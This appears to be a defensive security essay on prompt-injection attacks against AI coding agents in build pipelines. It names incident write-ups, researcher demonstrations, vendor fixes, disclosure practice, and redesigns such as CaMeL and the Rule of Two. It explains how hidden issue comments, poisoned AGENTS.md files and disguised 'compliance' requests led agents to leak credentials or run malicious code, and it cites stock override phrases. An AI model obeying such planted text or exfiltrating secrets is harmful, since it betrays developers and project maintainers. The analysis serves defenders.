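The other two attempts were issues aimed at an agent that the monitoring company Datadog uses to assign bug reports to teams. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the issues contained instructions to label every open issue and to edit the file that lists who must review changes. Claude ignored the instructions and assigned the reports as usual. Datadog also found that a successful injection against this agent couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or changed the code.

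These refusals are encouraging, but the attacks on Datadog were crude and openly told the model to ignore all previous instructions. Khan's test against Cline used text that looked like a routine error, and it worked every time, though on an older model. The choice of model also matters. In Anthropic's figures for two models of that period, quoted by Hamsen and colleagues, attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 when they had 100 tries, and 58.4% of the time against the cheaper Haiku 4.5 when they had ten. A project that saves money by running a small model on every issue may give up much of the protection.

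Company-wide rules limited the damage in another Datadog repository, which Sharma overlooks in concluding that Claude's refusal was the only defence that held. There, the attacker got code to run through a file name. The first malicious command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, but failed. Datadog's automated reviewer raised an alarm 16 seconds after that, too late to stop the job from starting. A second attempt succeeded 18 minutes later. Because the rules kept the attacker from changing the main branch or any release, the attacker managed only a harmless commit on a new branch. Datadog fixed the workflow the same day.

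### Amazon Q and Nx in 2025

Two earlier attacks also put prompts inside published software. Neither was strictly a prompt injection.

In July 2025, an attacker used an over-privileged token in Amazon's build pipeline to add code to the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code. The code, which Amazon released to users in version 1.84.0, was meant to start the agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running, and replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

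In August 2025, attackers stole an npm publishing token from Nx, a popular build tool, by exploiting a workflow that pasted pull request titles into a shell command. They then published versions of Nx that searched developers' machines for secrets. If the malware found Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, it started the agent with permission checks off and prompted it to look for valuable files. The tampered Trivy extension used the same idea six months later.

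The attackers' code was already running on the machine when the agents started, and the prompt reached the agents as though the user had typed it. Training a model to distrust tool outputs does little against this attack, because the malicious request doesn't come from a tool output. A model may still refuse because the request itself looks harmful.

### A chronology of Claude Code Action

The Claude Code Action flaws below are demonstrations by researchers, although attackers exploited similar misconfigurations elsewhere.

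By default, the action checks that whoever triggers it can already change the project's code, so most strangers' issues don't start it. In January 2026, RyotaK found that this check let every bot through. Anthropic had assumed that a project's administrators choose its bots, but anyone can create a GitHub bot and use it to open issues on public projects. Only one of the action's two modes also checked for a human user.

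A stranger's issue could therefore reach an agent whose job held credentials to change the repository. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in Claude Code Action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days.

The day after that fix, RyotaK reported that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky and advised using it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But a job that can label issues can also edit them. An attacker who hijacked the sorting agent could rewrite a maintainer's issue just before a more powerful agent read it, and that agent would treat the new text as the maintainer's own.

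| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic had assumed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 January | A bot that starts the agent belongs to someone the project trusts | Bots can't start the agent by default |
| 17 January to April | The public summary of a job is safe to publish | The summary is off by default |
| 17 January to April | An issue still contains what its trusted author wrote | The agent ignores issues and comments edited after the job starts |
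| 17 January to April | Programs the agent starts can safely inherit its secrets | The harness removes secrets from what those programs inherit |
| 29 April to 5 May | Isolating the shell is enough to protect the secrets | The file-reading tool refuses certain system files |

Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 under CVSS 4.0 and paid $4,800 in total. The attack on Cline, which had a similar configuration, came a month after RyotaK reported the example workflow. Better defaults in the action could not fix workflows that maintainers had already copied with the risky setting on.

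The last row of the table is Microsoft's finding. By then, Anthropic had isolated the shell and removed secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran inside the main Claude Code process, which still had them. In a laboratory test, a planted instruction got the agent to read the project's Anthropic API key. Microsoft disguised the request as routine compliance work and had the agent alter the key, so neither Claude nor GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets stopped the attack.

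Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.128, blocks access to a list of sensitive system files. This closes the reported route and barely affects users, who rarely need those files. Running the tool under the same isolation as the shell would have been more thorough, because the process would not have contained the secret, whatever file the agent opened.

Microsoft began this research after it saw people trying prompt injections on public repositories. One attempt targeted a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could edit files and open pull requests. The attacker asked for a "diagnostic telemetry" feature, and the agent added a hidden element that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if a maintainer had accepted the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy for practice. The injection worked on the agent, but there is no evidence that it harmed anyone.

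### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, who also found the flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, tested whether one approach would work against different vendors' agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan called the attack "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. The attack uses GitHub in place of such a server. The attacker writes instructions in an issue or pull request, and the agent posts the stolen secrets back to GitHub.

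The table follows Guan's account, which appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

| Product | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a pull request comment | Rated it 9.4, blocked one program, added warnings to the documentation, and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | A Gemini API key, in a public issue comment | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
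| GitHub Copilot's agent | Four credentials, in a pull request | Closed the report, reopened it after an appeal, and paid $500 |

Claude Code Security Review put the title of each pull request directly in the model's prompt. It didn't limit the agent's tools, and it gave the programs the agent ran all the job's secrets. Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That position makes sense only if maintainers use the tool just for contributors they already trust, but a security review is most useful for contributions from everyone else. Guan objected that blocking one program left other ways to read the same secrets.

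Copilot is the most informative case because GitHub had added three safeguards outside the model, each of which relied on a false assumption. GitHub removed secrets from the shell's environment, but the shell could still access other processes that held them. It scanned the agent's changes for leaked credentials, but the scanner recognised credentials only in their usual form. It also limited network access with a firewall, but the firewall had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the credentials.

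The Copilot attack did require a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a hidden comment, so the maintainer would have seen only an ordinary request. GitHub called the exposure of secrets "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring tighter restrictions.

Guan's findings were demonstrations, and whether a project was exposed depended on its workflow. Where GitHub withheld secrets from a stranger's pull request, an attacker could steal much less. But maintainers had few ways to learn about the problem, since The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies had published an advisory.

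### Gemini CLI and Codex

According to Witts, Novee's Elad Meged tested Gemini CLI and Codex under the same conditions as Claude Code, in each vendor's own repository with the default settings.

Google's flaw affected Gemini CLI in headless mode, which runs without a user. Nobody is there to answer a trust prompt, and Gemini CLI treated the folder as trusted. In a public project, that folder may contain a stranger's pull request. According to Novee's description in The Hacker News (2026), an outsider could make Gemini load their files as its configuration and run commands before the sandbox started. This part of the attack didn't depend on the model, so it resembles GitSpawn more than a prompt injection.

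OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, which reflects an easy attack over the internet that needs no account privileges or action by the victim. In its June entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

Google fixed the flaw in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. It changed how headless mode decides whether to trust a folder, and warned that some existing pipelines might stop working. Maintainers may therefore have to review and update their workflows. The change is still a better fix than blocking particular settings, because headless mode no longer trusts folders by default.

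Accounts of the flaw differ. SC Media describes an attack that stole credentials from the environment of the parent process of the agent's shell, similar to what Guan found in Copilot. Google's advisory covers both the trust problem and a failure to enforce limits on tools, so the accounts may describe different parts of the same attack.

The Codex finding involved OpenAI's workflow for spotting duplicate issues, which ran the agent more than once in the same folder. An instruction planted in an issue could get the first run to write an AGENTS.md file. The next run would load that file as guidance, as if it came from the project's maintainers, so the issue could control a run that had never read it.

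Underhill reports that OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Separating the stages is a sound fix for OpenAI's repository and requires little beyond some extra set-up. But other projects that run Codex several times in one folder have to make the same change themselves. Codex can't simply ignore AGENTS.md, because developers rely on it.

### How many projects are exposed

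Hamsen and colleagues found more than 10,000 public workflows that use Claude Code Action. Many of them probably keep the default that blocks outside users, so the number of exposed projects could be a small fraction of that total. RyotaK says that "many repositories" inherited the unsafe settings from Anthropic's example but gives no number. The count of 10,000 also leaves out private repositories and other vendors' agents.

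A fairer estimate would count only workflows that let strangers start an agent, give it useful secrets or permissions, and leave it a way to send data out or change something. Microsoft recommends that no pipeline agent have all three, a principle known as the Rule of Two.

Many pipeline agents could do their jobs with far less access than Cline's had. Datadog published a sample workflow in which an agent sorts pull requests into new features, bug fixes and documentation. The agent can read one file, which contains the title, and write its answer to another. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of the three allowed words, and only the final step, which applies the label, receives the GitHub token. An attacker who hijacked this agent could make it mislabel a pull request. The agent also can't search the code, recognise duplicates or reply to the contributor, which is a loss for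 maintainers who want those functions.

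## Why fixing each flaw has not ended the problem

Vendors have fixed many of the flaws that researchers reported in coding agents, and researchers have kept finding more. Some of that is normal for young software. A more basic explanation is that attackers exploit the same ability that makes the agents useful. The argument runs as follows:

1. A coding agent is useful because it acts on what it reads.
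2. No fixed rule can separate helpful text from hostile text by content alone.
3. A fix can therefore close one route for an attack, but it can't end the whole class of attacks.

Aonan Guan, who found the Comment and Control attacks, holds much the same view. Guan told SecurityWeek that the injected text is "context that the agent is designed to process", not a bug.

### Acting on outside text

Agents must act on what they read. To fix a leap-year bug, for example, an agent has to learn from the README how to run the tests, so a stranger's text has to influence which command it runs. But this doesn't mean the same text must be able to make the agent send the developer's access tokens to a website.

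*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can read untrusted content for information without that content changing its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. The distinction between information and instructions is blurry, because a sentence like "Run the tests this way" is both information about the project and an instruction to run something.

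How much an agent must act on outside text depends on its job. The agent in Datadog's sample workflow sorts pull requests and can do little more than read a title and record a category. An agent that sets up and runs an unfamiliar project for a developer must be able to do far more.

### Telling hostile text from helpful text

Suppose two READMEs contain the same instruction to run a set-up script before the tests. One project's script creates a test database, and the other's steals credentials. A filter that reads only the README can't tell which script is safe. It could read the script too, but the script may download something else. Lists of suspicious phrases do even worse because, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

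Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that attackers can always add a false claim that would, if true, make the action they want appropriate. In their example, the sender of an email requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. An agent will pay fraudsters if it believes all such claims and refuse genuine refunds if it ignores them all.

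Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user hadn't granted. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta built them to catch cruder attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and a larger model might do better. The test is therefore modest evidence, and the case rests mainly on the argument, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call informal.

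*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that represent instructions and data in the same space cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless their architecture enforces a separation between the two. Imperfect prevention could still stop almost all attacks.

Defenses can also use evidence other than the content itself. An agent could ask the head of department about the refund. A harness can check which account wrote a hidden comment, whatever the comment claims, as Nakibly and Babo recommend. An attacker can't supply either kind of evidence by writing more text.

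A defender can also limit what the agent is able to do, instead of judging whether the text it reads is malicious. An agent can't leak a token that isn't on the machine, however persuasive the injected text is. Closing one route will therefore probably leave others open, but only as long as the agent reads the same sources and keeps the same access.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection is the obvious precedent for those hoping for a complete fix. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places it in a family of flaws that let an attacker's data act as instructions. Others include buffer overflows, where oversized input spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers. In each case, programmers made the most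 progress by separating data from instructions, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

Progress against SQL injection was slow even though a sound fix was available. According to David C, the flaw dates from the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of break-ins to bring better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

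Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets the database work out the structure of a command before it receives the visitor's input. The input can then only fill in a value. English has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions written in it. Coding agents are also harder to protect because they need text such as a README to influence their commands, whereas a website loses nothing by preventing a visitor's surname from working as a database command.

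The strongest reply to David C is that, even if all of this is true of the model, the separation can be enforced outside it. Ordinary software between the model and its tools can block actions under fixed rules, even when an injection has changed what the model tries to do. Narisetty's team tested one such system, Progent, with a small open-weight model on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injection attacks. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack that the team designed with Progent's defences in mind did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

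Narisetty and colleagues treat this as a single small data point from a weak model and one attack template. They also warn that developers have mostly tested such systems against fixed sets of attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had looked strong on such tests.

The reply is persuasive, and David C would largely agree with it, since he also recommended fixed limits outside the model. But it doesn't give coding agents an equivalent of the parameterised query, because the outside rules still have to permit whatever the task requires, and most programming tasks require running the project's own code.

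Parameterised queries did not fully secure websites. As *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out, developers still had to control who could log in and what each user could do. Similarly, even if a model never confused data with instructions, someone would still have to decide what its agent may do.

### Four kinds of fix

Vendors and maintainers have mostly responded to reported flaws by repairing a faulty check, removing a power the agent had in one setting, changing a default, or declaring the behaviour intended.

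| Case | Kind of fix | Did a bypass follow? | Feature lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's blocklist of command options | Repaired check | Yes, through later filter flaws | Unlisted options need approval |
| Copilot's editor settings file | Repaired check | Yes, through another project file | Changing settings needs approval |
| Cursor's list of MCP servers | Repaired check | Yes, through an error in comparing file names | Creating the list needs approval |
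| Claude Code's background use of Git | Repaired check | Yes, through its cloud review feature | None |
| Plugin versions in Claude Code and Codex | Repaired check | None reported | None |
| Shell access in Anthropic's own issue workflow | Removed power | Yes, through file reading and then web requests | Running commands in that workflow |
| File reading in Claude Code Action | Removed power | None reported | Reading certain system files |
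| Claude Code Security Review | Removed power | Not fully tested, but Guan expects one | Use of one program |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent | Removed power | None reported | Automatic issue sorting |
| Bots that start Claude Code Action | Changed default | Yes, through Anthropic's example workflow | Bots can't start it by default |
| Folder trust in unattended Gemini CLI runs | Changed default | None reported | Some pipelines need updating |
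| Git in untrusted VS Code folders | Changed default | None reported | Git features until the user trusts the folder |
| Claude Code's vague trust prompt | Declared intended | Not needed | None |
| Rehberger's attack on auto mode | Declared intended | Not needed | None |
| Misleading link names in Claude Code | Declared intended | Not needed in affected versions | None |

Four of the five repaired checks had a reported bypass. The exception compares a downloaded plugin with the approved version, a test that has one right answer and requires no judgement about what is dangerous. These cases are not a random sample, because researchers like to publish bypasses, and the lack of a reported bypass for the fifth check may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

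Cline removed the agent entirely, which worked well. Removing the agent's shell access in Anthropic's workflow worked badly because the agent still had other ways to reach secrets and send them out. Most of the fixes without a reported bypass took something away from users, although few people will miss being able to read those system files.

Claude Code's list of trusted websites shows how a correct repair can leave the larger mistake in place. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6486* (2026) records a February fix for a check that could accept an attacker's site as a trusted one. The flaw that became CVE-2026-54316 in June involved Hugging Face, which was on the list, so Anthropic then had to address what the harness let the agent do on trusted sites.

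Google responded to Comment and Control by adding "guardrail prompts" to Gemini's instructions and leaving its tools unchanged, according to SecurityWeek. This response doesn't fit any of the four kinds. It protects users only if the model follows the new instructions rather than the attacker's.

### Friendly Fire

Some attacks target the agent's judgement. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published one called Friendly Fire. It affects developers who ask Claude Code or Codex to check someone else's library for security problems. A thorough check may involve running some of the library's code, so the agent has to decide whether that code is safe to run before it has finished checking it.

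Khlaaf and Milanov planted text that made a malicious program look like part of the project's routine checks. Both agents ran the program while automatic review was on, resulting in remote code execution. The agents had in effect trusted the project's documentation to describe its tools accurately.

Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged against Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code and ran it anyway. They report repeated success but give no success rate, and both vendors have released newer models since, so the attack may work less often today. Claude Code had already caught a cruder real-world attempt, in which the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik planted an instruction for agents to delete code.

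The attack was outside the scope of both vendors' disclosure policies, but Khlaaf and Milanov informed them anyway. They advise organisations with safety-critical systems not to let any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most work with open-source software.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the weakness. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames a common set-up that combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as a safeguard. This seems the better diagnosis. On a disposable machine with no credentials or network access, the agent could run the malicious program and do little damage. Sandboxes have flaws too, as Khlaaf and Milanov object, but the attacker would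 then need a way out of the sandbox as well as a convincing README.

### Which reports get a CVE

Vendors disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Wiz reported the GhostApproval flaw in six products. Amazon and Cursor issued CVEs for it, Google was still considering one when Wiz published, and Anthropic rejected the report. A product's CVE count therefore depends partly on its vendor's policy.

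The vendors paid for the reports on Comment and Control but published no advisories. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens.

The Next Web notes that the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws, which come from a model's behaviour as much as from a coding error. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions, which works poorly for models because no version is immune to every injection. But that difficulty doesn't excuse vendors from disclosing changes to ordinary software. When Anthropic blocked a program that the attack had used, it created a safer version and left some users on a less safe one, which a CVE record could have listed.

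Many projects pin their pipelines to one version of a tool, and they lose the most when no advisory appears. Guan told The Register that people pinned to a vulnerable version "may never know they are vulnerable". Security scanners rely on published records, so they can't flag the old version. Their maintainers also have no particular reason to search old job logs or replace credentials that may have leaked.

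CVE-2026-54316 did get an advisory, and it was useful. Red Hat could tell customers that its OpenShift Dev Spaces product included an affected version of Claude Code. GitLab offers to detect the flaw with its dependency scanner, and its copy of the advisory includes an instruction for people who update manually to install the fix. Everyone else had already received it through automatic updates.

Anthropic and the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw's severity differently. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, lists the score of 6.0 from Anthropic's advisory, while the database gives 9.1. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, but most of the gap comes from different assumptions about theft and the victim's involvement. With Anthropic's assumptions on those two points, the database's formula gives 6.5, which is still medium.

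A single judgement can change a flaw's severity score substantially. Anthropic gave CVE-2026-54316 a score of 6.0, while the flaw it fixed in February scored 7.1 (high) under the same version of CVSS. The only difference in the inputs was that CVE-2026-54316 required certain conditions to be in place first. A company that rushes out fixes only for critical flaws would treat CVE-2026-54316 as an emergency under the database's score and as routine under Anthropic's. The US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-54316 when it assessed the flaw in June.

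### The case for patching

Patches are still worth having. A sound patch to ordinary software blocks the route it covers on every attempt, and an attacker who loses a reliable flaw has to find another, which takes time and skill. A model's resistance, however, tends to fail under repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5, an older model, in which adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

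Patches can also make attacks easier to notice if someone is reading the logs, because a blocked attempt leaves failed tool calls there. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their method, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

Fixes seem to have eliminated some kinds of flaw, such as dangerous Git settings in untrusted VS Code folders and, where a filter splits commands as the shell does, most tricks with quotation marks. Neither fix involves deciding whether English text is hostile.

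The rising number of reports is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because researchers are searching harder. Wiz investigated one question about symbolic links in six products and found a flaw in all six. Microsoft researchers used an AI model to look for flaws in Claude Code Action. They found none in an hour of probing from the outside, but succeeded after giving the model the software's code and directing its analysis. As this kind of help becomes easier to get, reports could increase even while the products improve.

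Attackers can use the same help, so slow patches will become riskier. Anthropic took six days to fix the flaw Microsoft reported, while Google took nearly three months to fix GhostApproval in Antigravity. However, ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone exploited GhostApproval in the wild.

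## Redesigns that keep the agent useful

When Cline removed its issue-sorting agent, its maintainers had to go back to sorting issues by hand. A project can often keep more of the feature by dividing the work, so that no single run of the model has everything an attacker needs.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a test for whether an agent has too much power at once. It considers three properties:

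- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three properties per session. A new session starts with an empty model input, so nothing a stranger wrote carries over. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Microsoft recommended Meta's rule for build pipelines in June 2026. It also advises using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for unfamiliar use of a key.

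Meta's Rule of Two draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that reads strangers' issues and can change the code a project releases, even if the agent can't send data out. The rule covers this agent only if the team counts the release code as a sensitive system. A team that counted only passwords and customer records as sensitive would wrongly judge the agent safe.

One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and can change them. To follow the rule, Meta would filter everything the agent reads by author. That could work for a company that writes most of its own code, but most projects depend on packages that strangers maintain.

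An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. It could start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens anything private. In the reverse order, it could leak the private files it had read as soon as it went online.

### An issue-sorting agent in two jobs

Suppose the leap-year project's issue-sorting agent reads bug reports from strangers, holds a GitHub token and can post comments. It has all three properties. The maintainers could replace it with two jobs and a check between them, much like Datadog's sample workflow for pull requests:

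1. The reading job gives the issue to a model and asks for one label from a fixed list of 16. It holds no GitHub token or other secret. A separate program holds the model's API key and forwards the requests.
2. Ordinary code compares the answer with the list. Any other answer becomes "needs a person", which is one of the 16 labels.
3. The labelling job gets the label from that check and the issue's number from GitHub. It holds a token that can change labels, but it runs no model and never receives the issue's text.

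The reading job handles untrusted input but has no secrets and cannot change the project. The labelling job has a secret and can change the project, but it receives no untrusted text.

A choice among 16 labels carries 4 bits of information (log₂ 16), the same as four yes-or-no answers. An attacker who completely controls the model can therefore only choose the wrong label. The labelling job can't run a command hidden in the issue because the command never reaches it.

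The four-bit limit alone wouldn't protect a key. If the reading job held a random 128-bit key, an attacker could file 32 issues and have the model reveal four bits through each public label. The attacker can't steal the key because the reading job doesn't have it.

The maintainers also have to choose the labels carefully. If "ready to merge" starts another workflow, an injected prompt could trigger it even though the reading job outputs only four bits. The reading job also mustn't share a cache with the jobs that publish releases, which was the mistake in Cline's pipeline.

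Like Datadog's agent, the two-job version can't reply to contributors, but it could still help find duplicates by returning the number of an earlier issue. With 10,000 earlier issues, that answer would carry about 13 bits of information. An attacker could get a valid report marked as a duplicate, but a maintainer can undo that.

### Passing facts without passing text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to harder tasks. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and can pass the acting agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The number of values is also limited, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

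In their bug-fixing design, the quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a bug category, the likely size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A second agent, which hasn't read the report, uses these to write three plans. A judge that has read the report picks one but returns only its number. The last agent makes the repair in a clean copy of the code.

Jacob's team reports that attack success fell to zero in its tests, as the design should guarantee. A false bug report can still lead the agent to edit working code, which the team places outside its threat model. The design also treats the repository as trusted, so it doesn't protect against instructions planted in the README. It also loses information needed to fix some bugs, since a line number can direct the agent to the date function but doesn't show what date the user expected.

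### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and can use tools while a second model, without tool access, reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a developer asks the agent to email a summary of this week's bug reports to a colleague called Maria.

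1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools. It doesn't receive any bug reports.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the reports, has them summarised, and emails the summary to Maria.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the reports in a variable that the planning model never reads.
4. The interpreter gives the reports to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
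5. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from, so it knows that the summary derives from the bug reports.
6. Before it sends the email, it checks that record against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

This design is the closest thing so far to a parameterised query for agents, because the program's structure is fixed before the untrusted data arrives. If a bug report contains an instruction to email the developer's files to a stranger, the program has no step for sending them and the report can't add one, though the attacker can still make the summary false.

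Unlike a network allowlist, CaMeL's policy can also take account of which data is going to which recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a hijacked agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message.

Redesigns can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. CaMeL stopped every attack, while 41.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. But it completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. Hu's team gave CaMeL fewer retries than its default, and puts its originally reported completion rate at about 35%.

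*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with losing half the tasks. However, Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design and used an older model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extended version of CaMeL tended to reduce task performance less with more capable models, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks.

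Better models may not solve the problem for coding. To fix the leap-year bug, the planning model would have to write its program before anyone had opened the README or seen a test fail. The program can include branches only for outcomes the planner expected, and debugging is mostly reacting to outcomes nobody expected.

CaMeL's protection also has gaps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that track data but not a program's branches can miss a leak. For example, if a program takes one of two visible actions depending on the quarantined model's answer, a planted instruction can make that answer depend on a private note. The attacker can then learn about the note by seeing which action the program takes.

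Another gap appears when agents delegate tasks to each other. Peters-Gill's team protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which a coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. Each agent worked as intended, but the messaging agent treated everything in a request from another agent as trusted instructions from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outsider.

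The team's fix sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix.

### Six patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six approaches, including CaMeL. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

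| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Corrupt the answer about its own document |
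| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles results by name, without reading them | Make those results wrong |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a whole program before reading untrusted data | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the reply through other text that remains |

The last pattern mainly helps against direct injection. The issue-sorting example is close to map-reduce, with ordinary code acting on each answer.

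In one of the three designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, the user must confirm sensitive actions. This is tiring and easy to get around, since a hijacked agent could add a malicious package to the project's dependencies for the developer to install later. Another design lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions, which greatly limits what it can do.

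The safest design has a quarantined model convert outside code into a strictly formatted list of its functions, with a limit such as 30 characters on each name. The coding agent therefore never sees the documentation's explanations or examples, which are often what a programmer most needs. Beurer-Kellner's team doubts that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and recommends building agents for specific jobs instead.

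### Short hints for a bug-fixing agent

Hu and colleagues tried to keep more of a coding agent's flexibility. Their Twin Agent has one agent that reads the untrusted bug report and another that edits the code and runs commands. At each step, the first agent may send the second a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next. A detector checks each hint for planted instructions.

The researchers tested Twin Agent with GPT-5.2 on 232 real bugs, adding instructions to the bug reports to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of attacks on it succeeded. When the researchers let no information pass between the two agents, no attack succeeded, but no bugs were fixed because the agent making the fixes had no information about them. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and resisted every attack in the standard test, but cost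 about twice as much to run.

Unlike the 16 labels, a 100-character hint can hold a command, so the team relies on short injections being too weak to fool a good model. To test this, it optimised malicious hints against the acting agent and planted text that made the reader copy them. The reader copied the hints every time, and 11 of the 232 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. None of those 11 succeeded again when the team reran each one five times, so luck played a large part. But an attacker can try repeatedly by filing more than one issue on a public project.

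Twin Agent is a promising compromise for repairing a trusted codebase using bug reports from strangers. Like Jacob's design, it lets the acting agent read the repository directly, so it offers much less protection when the repository itself contains malicious instructions.

### Tracking untrusted data through the shell

Another approach lets the agent work normally while software tracks what it has read. Each piece of data gets two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several sources takes the strictest label of each kind. The harness then blocks an action, or asks the user, only if the labels show a possible danger.

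This is difficult for a coding agent because the text of a shell command may not show which files it will open. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command actually reads and which servers it contacts. Flowsh holds back file changes until the command finishes, then checks the labels and applies the safe changes. It checks each network request before sending it, because a sent request can't be undone. It stores the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

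Under the policy Kim's team tested, a command that has read untrusted data can write only to the project and temporary folders. It can contact a server only if that server may receive everything the command has read. A command that has read only trusted data can contact any server, even if the data is private.

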